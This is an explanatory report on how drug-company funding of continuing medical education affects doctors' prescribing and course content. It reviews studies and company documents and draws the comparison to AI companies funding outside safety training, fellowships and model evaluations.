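# Industry-funded medical education and AI company funding of safety training, evaluation and research: what the medical record shows about sponsor influence

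## What is industry-supported continuing medical education, and why compare it with AI safety?

Continuing medical education (CME) is the learning that doctors do after they finish their training, through courses, conferences, hospital lectures, online modules and journal articles. In the United States, drug and device companies pay for part of it. This funding has been contentious for decades because the companies also sell the products that doctors learn about and then prescribe or use. Researchers have studied its effects, and the profession has had rules since 1992 on how teaching organisations may accept it.

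Companies that build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) have begun to pay for comparable work in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. They fund courses, fellowships and research, and support outside organisations that test their models. Medicine has had this kind of sponsorship for much longer, so it is a natural place to look for evidence about sponsor influence.

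### Why doctors take CME, and who provides it

Most doctors need CME to keep their licence. Of the 67 boards that license US doctors, 63 require at least 15 hours a year, according to the Federation of State Medical Boards' *Continuing Medical Education Board-by-Board Overview* (2026). California's board for medical doctors requires 50 hours every two years and Illinois requires 150 every three years, while Indiana sets no number. Fifty-five boards also require particular topics, such as opioid prescribing.

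The American Medical Association (AMA) owns the main credit system for this learning. An hour of a live or recorded course earns one credit, but other formats have a fixed value, with one credit for a journal article and three for reviewing a manuscript. The AMA originally approved the teaching organisations itself. In 1981 it and six other organisations formed the Accreditation Council for Continuing Medical Education (ACCME), which took over that job and shares it with state medical societies. Once ACCME accredits an organisation, that accredited provider certifies its own courses for credit. Doctors also use the credits for specialty certification, hospital privileges and membership of professional societies, as ACCME and the AMA's *Glossary of Terms and Definitions* (2021) explains.

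In its report on 2025, ACCME (2026) counted 1,518 accredited providers. Hospitals and health systems were the largest group, with 676, followed by 319 professional societies, 229 publishing and education companies and 168 medical and health-science schools. The publishing and education companies made up 15% of providers but accounted for 47% of physician participation.

Drug and device makers cannot join this list. ACCME calls them ineligible companies, meaning companies whose main business is making, marketing or selling health products used by or on patients. Their subsidiaries cannot become providers either, even if the parent company sets up a firewall.

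### From the company's grant to the audience

An ineligible company can still give a provider money or goods for an accredited activity. ACCME calls this commercial support. Suppose a medical society plans a course on preventing strokes, and the maker of a blood thinner is willing to help pay for it. ACCME's *Standards for Integrity and Independence in Accredited Continuing Education* (2020) specify how the money must get from the company to the course.

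Before the course begins, the society and the company must sign a written agreement on the terms, conditions and purposes of the grant. The company then pays the society, and may not directly pay a speaker, a hotel or a doctor who attends. The society chooses the speakers and plans the content without the company's involvement. It may use the grant to pay the speakers' fees and travel and to lower the price of the course for everyone, even to zero, but not to pay for attendees' travel or lodging. Before the teaching starts, the society must tell the audience which company gave support, by name and without a logo. It also keeps an account of how it spent the money, which either ACCME or the company can ask to see.

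Medical device companies in Europe also fund professionals' education indirectly. The Embassy of Good Science's *Industry-funded continuing medical education* reports that the code of the trade association MedTech Europe bars companies from sponsoring individual professionals directly, so they give educational grants to societies and healthcare organisations instead.

The company still decides whether to support a given course. In its ethics guidance, the AMA warns that industry money could influence which CME is available as well as what it contains. It advises avoiding such money where possible, but accepts that some good courses may need it.

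Companies can also buy advertisements or rent exhibit booths at the same conference. ACCME treats those payments as promotion and counts them separately from commercial support. A provider may not include a booth in the terms of a grant, and at live events, marketing and accredited teaching in the same room must be at least 30 minutes apart.

### Conflict of interest, disclosure and mitigation

Suppose the best-known speaker on stroke prevention is a cardiologist who has earned consulting fees from the maker of the blood thinner. The cardiologist has a conflict of interest, meaning that a second interest, here the fees and the prospect of more, could sway a professional judgement about which drug to recommend. The conflict exists even if the cardiologist would have recommended the same drug without meeting the company, so the term is not an accusation.

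Disclosure means telling the audience about the conflict of interest without removing it. For example, an opening slide might name the company and list the cardiologist as its consultant. The cardiologist keeps the contract, and the listeners must decide how much to discount the advice.

Mitigation means reducing the conflict's effect. The society could ask an expert with no industry ties to review the slides before the talk, or give the section on choosing a drug to someone else. The cardiologist could also end the contract, but past fees would still count because ACCME has providers ask every speaker and planner about all financial ties to ineligible companies over the previous 24 months, with no minimum amount.

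ACCME requires both mitigation and disclosure when a financial tie bears on the content. In 2020 it changed the word "resolve" to "mitigate" but kept the requirement the same. "Mitigate" is more accurate, because reviewing a paid consultant's slides doesn't remove the financial tie. ACCME considers the conflict unresolvable for a company's own employees and, with a few exceptions, bars them from planning and teaching.

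Under the Standards, however, commercial support such as a grant creates no financial relationship between the company and the speaker, because the provider chose the speaker and paid the fee. A cardiologist with no consulting contract would therefore have nothing personal to disclose, even if the grant covered the entire fee. The audience learns the company's name, but ACCME does not require the provider to disclose how large the grant was or how much of the provider's budget depends on the next one.

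### How much of CME is sponsored

Accredited providers ran 242,511 activities in 2025, which drew 21.9 million physician interactions. An interaction is one doctor taking part in one activity, so a doctor who attends ten courses is counted ten times. Companies supported 17,638 of the activities, or 7.3%. ACCME's summary gives the supported share of physician interactions as 23%, but its detailed counts (4,814,237 of 21,936,699) give 22%. In 2024, company-supported activities made up 7% of activities and 22% of interactions (ACCME, 2025).

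The average audience follows from dividing interactions by activities:

- with commercial support: 4,814,237 ÷ 17,638 ≈ 273 physician interactions per activity
- without it: 17,122,462 ÷ 224,873 ≈ 76

Using the rounded 23% gives about 286 doctors per supported activity and 75 per unsupported one. On either calculation, supported activities reach more than three and a half times as many doctors on average.

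The averages differ widely by type of provider. At the 206 providers with a joint accreditation to teach doctors, nurses, pharmacists and other professions together, a supported activity averaged 308 physician interactions and an unsupported one 46. At nationally accredited providers that teach under ACCME's accreditation alone, the figures were 205 and 127. At the mostly local providers that state medical societies accredit, they were 54 and 53. These figures don't show that a company's money by itself attracts more doctors. Sponsorship can make a course free, which probably helps attract them, but companies may also prefer to fund providers that already reach many doctors.

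Activities, interactions, hours and dollars each measure something different. A count of activities gives a one-hour online module the same weight as a three-day conference. A count of interactions reflects audience size but not the time each doctor spends. In 2025, for example, a tenth of all physician interactions (2.2 million) came from 62 online search services, where doctors look up clinical questions in a database that a provider has vetted. Income shows how much providers rely on companies, but it gives an expensive course more weight than a cheap one of the same length.

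In 2020, companies supported 44,678 of 1,064,608 hours of instruction, or 4.2% (ACCME, 2021). ACCME has reported credits offered instead of hours since 2021, and its reports for 2024 and 2025 do not show how many of those credits had company support.

| Share with, or from, commercial support | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Hours of instruction offered | 4.2% | no figure |
| Activities | 9% | 7% |
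| Other health workers' interactions | 11% | 14% |
| Physician interactions | 13% | 22% |
| Providers' CME income | 32% | 22% |

The hours figure is so low because supported activities were short. They averaged 2.8 hours in 2020, compared with 6.5 for other activities. More than half were online modules that lasted little more than an hour and that a doctor could take at any time. Nearly half of all hours came from regularly scheduled series, which are the recurring lectures and case conferences that hospitals and medical schools run for their own staff. Companies supported only 101 of the 24,256 series. The year was also unusual because the pandemic cut providers' total income by about 27%.

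The 4.2% figure is a share of the hours offered, so a one-hour module counts once whether ten doctors take it or ten thousand do. Supported activities have larger audiences, so companies could be supporting well over 4.2% of the time doctors actually spend learning. ACCME publishes no figure for that share.

All of these percentages leave out advertising and exhibits, which brought providers $847 million in 2025, slightly more than the $842 million of commercial support. ACCME records that income by provider, not by activity. A lecture held next to company booths can therefore count as unsupported, so 7.3% is a low estimate of how often industry money is involved.

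### What makes the comparison with AI informative

In this comparison, an AI company is a developer of the most capable general AI models, such as Anthropic, Google, Meta or OpenAI. The comparison covers these companies' funding of training, evaluation, and safety research by people outside the company. Training means the courses and fellowships that prepare people to work on AI safety. Evaluation means work by third-party evaluators, organisations outside an AI company that test its models or review its safety practices. Some of their findings are published in a system card, the document that a company releases with a model to report its tests and known risks.

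Medicine's experience applies best to AI safety where the sponsor has a stake in the content. The maker of a blood thinner gains when doctors leave a course thinking well of its drug. *Cochrane review finds drug industry payments and promotion may influence prescribing volume* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that Cochrane, an organisation that pools medical studies, has linked industry payments and promotion to higher prescribing. An AI company likewise gains when an evaluator finds its new model safe enough to release. A sponsor has less at stake in a course on general research methods. ACCME makes a similar distinction when it lets a drug company's employee teach a subject unrelated to the employer's products.

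The audience also has to trust the content. A doctor at a lecture cannot rerun the trials behind a recommendation, and the patient who later takes the drug did not hear the lecture. Similarly, few of the customers and officials who read an AI system card could repeat the tests it reports. Specialists who read a technical paper on AI safety can often check at least part of it, so sponsorship of research may do less harm, or may do harm in a different way, by influencing which questions are studied.

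Finally, a body between sponsor and audience has to depend on the money. CME providers vary widely in how much they do. Seventy per cent reported no commercial support in 2025, while the 63 education companies with joint accreditation drew 69% of their CME income from it. A hospital could lose its sponsors and carry on teaching, but many of those companies might have to close. The question of financial dependence also applies to AI evaluators and fellowship programmes. But an evaluator that refused every payment could still depend on the company it evaluates, because it usually cannot test an unreleased model unless the company provides access. Medicine mostly lacks this complication, since a lecturer needs nobody's permission to discuss a drug that is already on the market.

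## Do doctors prescribe differently after sponsored education?

Most studies have found that doctors who attend company-sponsored courses, or who accept meals, samples or money from drug companies, prescribe more of those companies' drugs. Only a few of the studies looked at courses, and those are small. The larger, newer studies mostly cover payments to individual doctors, such as meals and speaking fees. It is also hard to tell how much of the extra prescribing the money caused, because companies may spend it on doctors who already favour their products.

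### Studies of courses and symposia

The study closest to an ordinary sponsored course is Bowman and Pearle's *Changes in Drug Prescribing Patterns Related to Commercial Company Funding* (1988). They surveyed 374 doctors who attended three CME courses, each funded mostly by a different drug company. Two courses covered calcium channel blockers and one covered beta blockers, both used to treat high blood pressure. The doctors estimated their own prescribing just before the course and again six months later. Carlat Psychiatry Blog's *Using CME to build market share* (2008), which quotes the paper at length, adds that the courses took place at Georgetown University and that Bowman and Pearle considered the competing drugs "basically similar" in benefits, side effects and cost. Doctors therefore had little medical reason to switch between them.

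The sponsor's drug gained share after all three courses. When the maker of Procardia paid for a course, Procardia's share of new prescriptions for calcium channel blockers rose from 47.9% to 53.5%. When the maker of its rival Cardizem paid, Cardizem's share rose from 31.4% to 50.1%, a relative increase of about 60%, and Procardia's ended at 29.3%. *Information from Pharmaceutical Companies and the Quality, Quantity, and Cost* (Spurling, Mansfield and colleagues, 2010) reports a gain of 12.4 percentage points after the beta blocker course.

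The two calcium channel blocker courses had the same subject and the same university but different sponsors, and a different drug gained the most after each. A steady national shift towards one drug would not explain both results. However, the courses had different audiences, and nobody checked the doctors' estimates against their actual prescriptions. Bowman and Pearle could match individual doctors' answers before and after only for the Cardizem course, where only 121 doctors (61.4%) returned both forms. At the beta blocker course, fewer than half replied each time, so some of the apparent change may come from different doctors answering.

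Bowman and Pearle suggested five reasons for the gains. The speakers may have favoured the sponsor's drug. Sales representatives may have talked to the doctors at the course, or visited them later. The course may have been part of a wider advertising campaign. Finally, the doctors may have enjoyed the course and felt well disposed towards the company that helped pay for it. Cervero and He, who reviewed the evidence for ACCME, played down the study partly because later rules prevented some of these causes. Carlat Psychiatry Blog replied that the rules had stopped sales contact at the event itself but not the other four. The survey cannot show which explanation is right, but under most of them the teaching itself contributed little to the gains.

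A larger change followed when a company paid for a holiday as well as the teaching. In *The effects of pharmaceutical firm enticements on physician prescribing patterns*, Orlowski and Wateska (1992) studied two all-expenses-paid symposia at resorts, each about a different intravenous drug. They interviewed ten invited doctors for each symposium and took their prescribing figures from hospital pharmacy records for the 22 months before each event and the 17 months after. Use of drug A rose from a mean of 81 units to 272 (about 3.4 times the earlier level), and use of drug B rose from 34 units to 87 (about 2.6 times). Most of the doctors who attended had believed that such a trip would not change what they prescribed.

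Because Orlowski and Wateska used pharmacy records, their figures do not depend on anyone's memory. They also found that use of the two drugs followed a significantly different pattern at other large hospitals and major medical centres nationally, which means national growth in the drugs' popularity does not account for the increase. But pharmacy stock records do not show who ordered a drug, so some of the increase may have come from doctors who did not attend the sponsored events. *Association between physicians' interaction with pharmaceutical companies and their clinical practices* (Brax, Fadlallah and colleagues, 2017) also points out that the study left out advertisements, sales visits and other marketing over the same period.

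Brax and colleagues describe another hospital study, in which Chren and Landefeld examined requests to add drugs to the formulary, the hospital's list of approved drugs. A drug usually has to be on this list before the hospital's doctors can routinely prescribe it. The study compared 36 doctors in Cleveland who had requested additions with 69 who had not. The odds of requesting a company's drug were 7.9 times as high among doctors who had accepted that company's money to attend a symposium. The study included so few doctors that the 95% confidence interval ran from 1.1 to 55.6, which supports a link but leaves its size very uncertain.

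Lieb and Scheurich (2014), in *Contact between Doctors and the Pharmaceutical Industry*, compared doctors with one another instead of following them over time. They emailed a questionnaire to 1,386 doctors in Bavaria and linked the answers to a year of each doctor's prescribing data. Only 160 (11.5%) replied. Of those who answered the question about sponsored CME, 62 said they never attended it and 95 said they did, eight of them frequently. Where a generic version of a drug existed, generics made up 83.3% of spending by doctors who never attended and 76.3% by those who did. Doctors who never attended also wrote fewer prescriptions for brands still under patent, 1.05 per patient compared with 1.27.

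This comparison covers brands in general, so it does not show whether attendees favoured the companies that paid for their courses. It also lacks data on prescribing before the courses. Doctors who distrust drug companies might both avoid their courses and prefer generics, so the difference could exist even if the courses changed nothing. Lieb and Scheurich recorded no other influences on prescribing and call their evidence preliminary. They suggest that more independent CME would probably change prescribing, which is plausible, but their data can't establish it.

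In their survey, about 58% of doctors said that sales representatives rarely or never influenced them. These doctors' prescribing did not differ significantly from that of doctors who felt influenced more often. How influenced doctors felt did not indicate what they prescribed, which fits the mistaken predictions before the resort symposia.

### What the systematic reviews add

Reviewers of the wider literature came to similar conclusions, but they relied on the same few course studies. Wazana (2000), in *Physicians and the pharmaceutical industry*, sought 538 studies and included 29. Wazana linked both attending sponsored CME and accepting money for travel or lodging to more prescribing of the sponsor's drug. One person extracted all the data, which leaves more room for error than the usual practice of two people working independently.

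Brax and colleagues used two independent reviewers, searched through 12,400 titles and found 19 studies that met their criteria, all from high-income countries. In 15 of them, contact with drug companies was consistently associated with more inappropriate prescribing, lower prescribing quality or higher costs. The other four had mixed results. Only four of the 19 concerned sponsored CME or money to attend it: Bowman and Pearle, Orlowski and Wateska, Chren and Landefeld, and Lieb and Scheurich.

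Six of the 19 studies reported figures that Brax and colleagues could combine. Two of the six concerned sponsored education, and the others covered sales visits, free samples and meals. The combined odds ratio was 2.52, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.82 to 3.50. If 20% of doctors with no company contact favoured a certain drug, an odds ratio of 2.52 would mean that about 39% of doctors with contact favoured it. This odds ratio should not be read as the effect of a course, because it averages over very different kinds of contact and over outcomes as different as formulary requests and the choice of a generic. Brax and colleagues found no difference between types of contact, but with two education studies they had little chance of detecting one.

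They rated the evidence as moderate in quality. *Interactions between physicians and the pharmaceutical industry generally and sales representatives specifically*, a review with a similar scope, rates the evidence as high in quality for industry-paid lunches, moderate for CME sponsorship and low for conference travel.

None of the 19 studies reviewed by Brax and colleagues was a randomised trial, although their criteria allowed them. None of the four education studies tested American accredited courses under the independence rules in force since 1992. Three used data from before then, and the fourth is German. Spurling and colleagues, who reviewed 58 studies of company information, excluded courses funded through unrestricted company grants. The evidence is therefore weakest for the grant arrangement that is now standard in the United States.

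### Larger studies of payments to doctors

Researchers have had much more data since the United States began publishing company payments to doctors in the federal Open Payments database. *Physician Payments from Industry Are Associated with Greater Medicare Part D Prescribing* (Perlis and Perlis, 2016) linked the 2013 payments to the prescribing of 725,169 prescribers in Medicare, the federal insurance programme that mainly covers older Americans. Companies had paid 47.1% of them. The median amount was only $138, but the mean was $1,750 because a few received far more. Prescribing costs rose with the amount received, a pattern known as a dose-response relationship.

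*Associations between pharmaceutical industry interactions with physicians and chronic nonmalignant pain management* (Gharbia, Iladiva and colleagues, 2026) reviewed ten American studies of opioids and other painkillers. Most of these used Open Payments records of general payments, which include meals, travel, speaking fees and consulting fees but not research funding. The studies contained 44 relevant comparisons. In 38 of them, clinicians who received company payments or had contact with companies prescribed more or had higher opioid costs. The other six tested policies that restricted marketing, and all pointed towards less prescribing.

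That count shows the direction of each result but not its size, so it is less decisive than it looks. Gharbia and colleagues could combine only two studies of spending. In those studies, opioid-related payments were associated with $4,785 more in opioid spending per doctor per year, but the two results differed widely.

The ten studies rarely examined sponsored education directly. Grants for accredited courses go to the course provider, so payment data are weak evidence about the people who attend. They are better evidence about speakers who also have consulting contracts and doctors who have lunch with sales representatives.

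### Do companies change doctors' habits or choose doctors who already agree?

A company has good reason to spend its money on doctors who are likely to prescribe its drug. Those doctors would then prescribe more of it than others even if the money had no effect, so the difference may reflect selection rather than influence. Brax and colleagues quote a warning about this from a Danish study by Søndergaard and colleagues, who used the drug company AstraZeneca's own records of sales visits. Doctors' preference for the promoted asthma drug rose after the first visit, but Søndergaard and colleagues could not rule out that representatives had picked practices more likely to adopt it.

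Doctors also choose which courses they take. A cardiologist who has already decided to try a new blood thinner may well choose a course about it. The course would then come before the extra prescriptions without causing them.

A before-and-after study of the same doctors partly solves this problem, because a lifelong preference for expensive brands can't explain a change in what they prescribe. But the study can't rule out other causes from around the same time, such as a new trial result, a price cut or a visit from a sales representative. A comparison group, such as the national figures that Orlowski and Wateska used, helps account for changes that affect everyone, but not for a sales campaign aimed at the one hospital being studied.

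Dose-response results are weaker evidence of cause than they first appear. We would expect prescribing to rise with payments if payments work, but also if companies reward or court their best customers. If a company bought each doctor one lunch for every 20 prescriptions the doctor wrote last year, the doctors with the most lunches would probably be the biggest prescribers again this year, even if the lunches had no effect on prescribing.

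The most useful test is by Mitchell, Dusetzina and colleagues (2023), in *Pharmaceutical industry payments and delivery of non-recommended and low value cancer drugs*. They studied Medicare patients who developed cancer between 2014 and 2019 and checked whether each patient's oncologist had received a payment connected with a particular drug in the previous year. Among oncologists with payments, the median total was between $60 and $156, depending on the drug. Mitchell and colleagues first compared patients of paid and unpaid oncologists, adjusting for the patients' characteristics and the year. They then compared patients of the same oncologist at times with and without a recent payment. This second comparison removes the effect of any constant difference between doctors, including a long-standing preference for the drug.

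| Treatment | Gap between paid and unpaid oncologists (percentage points) | Gap within the same oncologist (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Denosumab, a bone drug, for a type of prostate cancer where guidelines advise against it | 17.5 | 7.4 |
| Drugs that raise white blood cell counts, with chemotherapy that rarely requires them | 5.8 | 0.4 (not significant) |
| Nab-paclitaxel, where ordinary paclitaxel works as well and costs less | 7.6 | 1.7 |
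| A branded drug with a cheaper equivalent available | −4.6 | 1.2 (not significant) |

Less than half of the gap remained for denosumab, under a quarter for nab-paclitaxel, and almost none for the white blood cell drugs. Much of the difference between paid and unpaid doctors therefore seems to come from the doctors themselves, and studies that only compare the two groups probably overstate the effect of payments. But the remaining gaps for denosumab and nab-paclitaxel are hard to explain just by which doctors were paid, because oncologists used these drugs more often when they had recently received a payment than when they had not.

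The second method could overestimate or underestimate the effect of payments. A company might start paying a doctor just as the doctor becomes interested in its drug, which would make the payments look more effective than they are. If a payment's effect lasts for years, it would also influence prescribing during the doctor's "unpaid" periods, making the gap between paid and unpaid periods too small. Mitchell and colleagues also cite several other studies designed to separate cause from association, and conclude that these strongly suggest that payments affect prescribing.

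Restrictions on marketing provide another check because they apply to a whole institution, not just to the doctors a company prefers. The six policy comparisons in the review by Gharbia and colleagues examine such restrictions. Brax and colleagues also describe a study by Miller and colleagues of a North Carolina practice that removed its cupboard of free drug samples. Afterwards, the odds that an uninsured patient received a generic were 4.5 times as high. The study included only ten fully qualified doctors, and an institution that restricts marketing may make other changes too. But these results agree with those of the payment studies and are less likely to be explained by selection.

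Overall, the case that company contact changes some prescribing is fairly strong. The case that accredited teaching does so by itself is much weaker.

### Is it the teaching, the travel or the meal?

Orlowski and Wateska studied resort symposia that combined a lecture with a free holiday, so their results can't show what the lecture would have done alone. If the holiday caused most of the change in prescribing, the study has limited bearing on today's accredited courses, where grants can't cover attendees' travel or lodging.

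Meals alone are linked to prescribing. The largest study that Brax and colleagues reviewed, by DeJong and colleagues, covered 279,669 doctors with Medicare prescriptions. A single meal promoting a drug went with higher odds of prescribing it over its alternatives, from 1.18 times as high for a cholesterol drug to 2.18 times for an antidepressant. The study looked at a single point in time, so the selection problem fully applies. The doctors also presumably heard about the drug while they ate, which makes it hard to separate the food from the sales talk.

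Another study in the same review, by Yeh and colleagues, examined 2,444 Massachusetts doctors who prescribed statins, which lower cholesterol. Payments for educational training were associated with a 4.8% higher rate of brand-name prescribing, while other types of payment, including meals, showed no significant link. *Pharmaceutical companies and healthcare providers* covers two American studies of education-related payments from 2016 and reports that prescribing changed in both, but no more when the payments were larger. This makes it less likely that doctors were simply returning a favour in proportion to its value. It doesn't show whether they responded to the content, to the contact with the company or to being chosen for the training.

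A direct test would randomly assign doctors to the same course with or without a sponsor, and exclude travel, meals and sales visits from both versions. It would also need a version in which the sponsored speakers chose their own content, because much of a sponsor's influence could come through the choice of speaker and material.

### Could more prescribing mean better care?

Extra prescriptions are not necessarily bad. Mitchell and colleagues report that many doctors said industry-sponsored education brings new treatments to patients sooner. If doctors had been undertreating people at risk of stroke, a good course on blood thinners would increase prescribing, and the sponsor's profit would not harm the patients.

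The course studies offer little support for this defence, but they don't refute it. The drugs in Bowman and Pearle's study were about equally good, so switching between them would have made little medical difference. Lieb and Scheurich accept that their data can't show whether patients of doctors who prescribed more received better treatment. None of the 19 studies Brax and colleagues reviewed measured patients' health outcomes.

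Spurling and colleagues reviewed 58 studies, ten of which measured prescribing quality. They found no evidence that quality improved overall after doctors received information from companies. Some studies linked company information to lower quality, while others found no association. Some of the links were very weak. In a survey of 1,174 Australian general practitioners, those who attended more sponsored meetings scored worse on a question about treating high blood pressure, but the correlation was only 0.06. Only 6% of the doctors approached responded.

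One small study in that review shows how the same talk could improve one decision and worsen another. Spingarn and colleagues studied 75 hospital residents, doctors still in specialist training, after an academic who was also a drug company executive gave a talk on Lyme disease. For a mild case, none of the 22 residents who attended chose an appropriate oral antibiotic, compared with 21% of the 53 who did not attend. For a case with a serious heart complication, attendees were much more likely to choose the sponsor's drug, which was appropriate. They had apparently learned to use the drug without learning when it was unnecessary.

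The cancer study by Mitchell and colleagues gives stronger evidence of poor care, at least in some cases. Guidelines advised against denosumab for the patients in question, so its extra use after payments is hard to defend as the spread of a useful innovation. Extra use of nab-paclitaxel raised costs without a known benefit. But Mitchell and colleagues deliberately chose treatments that were either discouraged or poor value. Their results show that payments can be associated with worse prescribing, but don't show how often company money also helps a good drug reach patients who need it.

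## Does a sponsor's money change what is taught?

Researchers who examine courses or company documents have mostly found that sponsored teaching favours the sponsor, while those who ask attendees have mostly found that very few notice any bias. Both results can be true, because a slanted course can seem fair to someone who is learning the subject from it. But little of the evidence of bias comes from accredited courses run under recent rules, and it includes no comparison of a large set of sponsored courses with similar unsponsored ones.

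### Counting what speakers said

A simple way to test a sponsor's influence is to compare courses on the same subject that have different sponsors. Bowman (1986) did this in *The Impact of Drug Company Funding* with two university courses on calcium channel blockers, each funded by a different drug company. He counted how often each drug came up and whether the effects mentioned were good or bad. In *Changes in Drug Prescribing Patterns Related to Commercial Company Funding*, which covered the same kind of drugs, doctors later reported prescribing more of the sponsor's product.

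The sponsor's drug received 31% of all drug mentions in the first course and 60% in the second. Three calcium channel blockers were on sale in the United States at the time, so 31% is about what an even split would have given each. But in both courses, speakers were more likely to mention positive effects of the sponsor's drug than of its rivals, and when they compared drugs directly, they usually presented the sponsor's as better.

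The university already had guidelines meant to prevent this kind of bias. But with only two courses, one or two enthusiastic speakers could account for much of the result.

### What company documents show

Internal documents show more clearly how sponsored teaching can become biased. The drug company Parke-Davis sold gabapentin as Neurontin. US regulators approved it in 1993 for some epileptic seizures, but doctors began using it widely for pain and psychiatric conditions. In 2004 Parke-Davis's parent company, Warner-Lambert, admitted that it had illegally promoted the drug for unapproved uses. The court case gave researchers access to about 8,000 pages of documents, according to HealthDay's *Review Details Drug Companies' Reach*.

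Steinman, Bero and colleagues (2006), in *Narrative review*, analysed these papers, most of which date from 1994 to 1998. They concluded that Parke-Davis had used accredited CME events organised by outside firms to deliver promotional messages. Health Care Renewal's *The Stealth Marketing of Neurontin* (2006) quotes their extracts at length. One business plan includes the line "Medical education drives this market!!"

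Parke-Davis gave education companies "unrestricted" grants, which officially left the content to the recipients. But these companies also did other work for Parke-Davis, including planning how to promote gabapentin, so they had good reason to produce courses it would like. For one course, Parke-Davis representatives recruited doctors to take part, tracked attendance and were invited to a meeting on the curriculum.

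A memo about a pain symposium at a major university hospital describes a subtler method. Its author suggested an unrestricted grant and added: "In return, they will discuss the role of Neurontin in neuropathic pain". The organisers already had a very favourable view of the drug, so Parke-Davis didn't need to change their minds or write their slides. Choosing to fund people who already agreed with it, the kind of selection that complicates the studies of prescribing, was itself a form of influence. The organisers may have been entirely sincere, but the grant helped them reach more doctors.

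The analysis is limited because only one of the researchers read every document, and most of the documents came from the plaintiff. UCSF's *Drug company documents, now on web, reveal hidden marketing campaign* (2006) reports that three of the four researchers had served as unpaid expert witnesses in the case. The documents show that one company used accredited teaching as marketing after the first independence rules of 1992, but they don't show how common this was.

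Wyeth, which made hormone therapy for menopause, kept closer control over its material. *The Haunting of Medical Journals* describes a breast cancer forum that Wyeth and its communications agency, DesignWrite, held in Philadelphia in 2001. The forum was meant to develop a CME supplement, a separate publication carrying a medical journal's name. The two companies invited the speakers, assigned the topics and wrote the key messages, one of which was that the evidence linking hormone therapy to breast cancer was weak.

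A company's message can also reach an accredited course in which the company has no part. Companies train doctors to give promotional talks with company slides, and these talks carry no CME credit. *Off-Label Promotion, On-Target Sales* argues that the same doctors may then repeat the talk at an accredited course, because telling two audiences different things would be uncomfortable. Most of these doctors believe they are speaking independently.

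### Sponsored teaching about opioids

Opioid lectures at a Canadian medical school contained a dangerous error that suited the sponsors. Persaud, who attended the lectures as a student, described them in *Questionable content of an industry-supported medical school lecture series* (2013). The lectures were for students, not practising doctors, so the case falls outside CME and its rules. Drug companies gave at least CA$117,000 between 2002 and 2006 to develop the wider pain course. The lecturer also gave paid talks for some of the same companies, and the course manual and lecture notes contained no disclosure of this.

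The lectures listed oxycodone as a weak opioid, alongside codeine, and also as a strong one. Oxycodone is at least 1.5 times as potent as morphine, which the lectures correctly called strong. They also quoted a review article as finding "strong consistent evidence" that opioids relieve chronic pain. That sentence does not appear in the article, which warned that most trials were too short to assess long-term harms. Every case the students discussed ended with an opioid prescription.

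A curriculum committee reportedly reviewed the course every year without catching these problems, and the course won a teaching award. Persaud does not show that the companies wrote or requested the errors. The case also had no unsponsored course for comparison, so we can't tell from it how often independent lecturers make similar mistakes.

In *Continuing Medical Education and the Marketing of Fentanyl for Breakthrough Pain*, Infeld, Bell and colleagues (2019) did use a comparison to study an online module on breakthrough pain, which means temporary flares on top of a patient's usual pain. The module's sponsor made a fentanyl lozenge that regulators had approved for such flares only in cancer patients. Company papers summarised in UCSF Industry Documents Library's *Teva and Allergan Documents* (2024) show that the makers of these products encouraged wider use by promoting a "pain is pain"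 message. According to Mad in America, a website critical of the drug industry, Johns Hopkins University had accredited the module, and seven of the module's nine case studies were about patients whose pain did not come from cancer.

Infeld and colleagues randomly assigned 38 people to read either the module or an opioid guideline with no industry funding, then asked 23 of the readers for the main points. Eight of the 12 who had read the guideline named abuse or addiction as a major theme, but only three of those who had read the module did. The guideline mentioned death 26 times and the module never did. "Breakthrough pain" appeared 55 times in the module and once in the guideline, but a module on breakthrough pain would naturally use the term more.

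The comparison is imperfect because a guideline and a course have different purposes. This guideline also came from a society of interventional pain physicians, who treat pain with procedures such as injections and so have their own stake in how doctors view opioids. In *Increase your Confidence in Opioid Prescribing*, Goodwin, Lim and colleagues (2021) later looked for marketing messages in opioid courses that the US drug regulator had required manufacturers to fund.

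### Courses about a condition with no drug yet

A sponsor can gain from a course that never recommends its product. Around 2010, Boehringer Ingelheim was seeking approval for flibanserin, a drug for hypoactive sexual desire disorder (low sexual desire that causes distress). It could not legally promote the drug before approval, but it could promote awareness of the condition.

For *Hypoactive sexual desire disorder* (2015), Meixel, Yanchar and Fugh-Berman searched the internet in 2010 for free accredited modules about the condition in women and found 14. Boehringer Ingelheim had funded all of them, and 12 had at least one author with financial ties to the company. The researchers identified ten messages common to the modules, including that the condition is common and underdiagnosed, that doctors should raise the subject themselves, and that the lack of medicines discourages them from doing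 so. They call this practice "condition branding", in which a company promotes a condition while it develops a drug to treat it.

Graham McMahon, ACCME's president, objected in *Accreditation rules safeguard continuing medical education from commercial influence* (2015) that the article made "several misleading and unsupported claims". According to Policy and Medicine's *ACCME* (2015), he considered all ten messages appropriate teaching about an established disorder. The standard American manual of psychiatric diagnoses listed the condition at the time but later merged it with a disorder of arousal. A health agency with no drug to sell might also tell doctors that a condition is underdiagnosed. Meixel and colleagues had no unsponsored modules for comparison, so they could not show that the money changed the content.

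McMahon's objection does not explain why one company had paid for every module the search found. This may be partly because Meixel and colleagues looked only for free modules, which are more likely to have a sponsor. But doctors who wanted to learn about the condition without paying would have found the same modules.

### What attendees notice

Course evaluations usually ask whether the activity was free of commercial bias, and nearly everyone says it was. Steinman, who had led the gabapentin analysis, later worked with Boscardin and colleagues to test whether the answers varied with company funding. *Commercial influence and learner-perceived bias in continuing medical education* (2010) used evaluations from 213 accredited live activities at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), from 2005 to 2007. Companies paid nothing towards 73 of these, 20–49% of the costs of 45, and at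 least half the costs of 46.

In a UCSF study of continuing medical education, 97% of respondents at the median activity saw no commercial bias. Perceived bias did not vary detectably with the amount of company support or with 11 of 12 other features that might have introduced bias. On average, 56% of attendees returned the form. UCSF turned down proposals that had a single company sponsor or charged attendees nothing, so some of the courses most at risk of bias never entered the study, according to Policy and Medicine's *UCSF Study Shows Absence of Bias in Commercially Supported CME* (2010).

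Kawczak and Carey (2010) did include courses with a single sponsor. They studied 346 activities at the Cleveland Clinic in 2007, with 95,429 participants, about 70% of whom completed evaluations. Attendees were no more likely to see bias in sponsored activities than in others. Policy and Medicine's *Cleveland Clinic Study of CME Bias Found No Evidence of Difference* reports these results and cites them as a reason not to ban commercial support.

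*Low Rates of Reporting Commercial Bias by Physicians* (Ellison, Hennekens and colleagues, 2009), the largest study, analysed 1,064,642 evaluations of online activities. Doctors reported bias 1.75 times as often when a company had supported the activity, but in fewer than 1% of evaluations.

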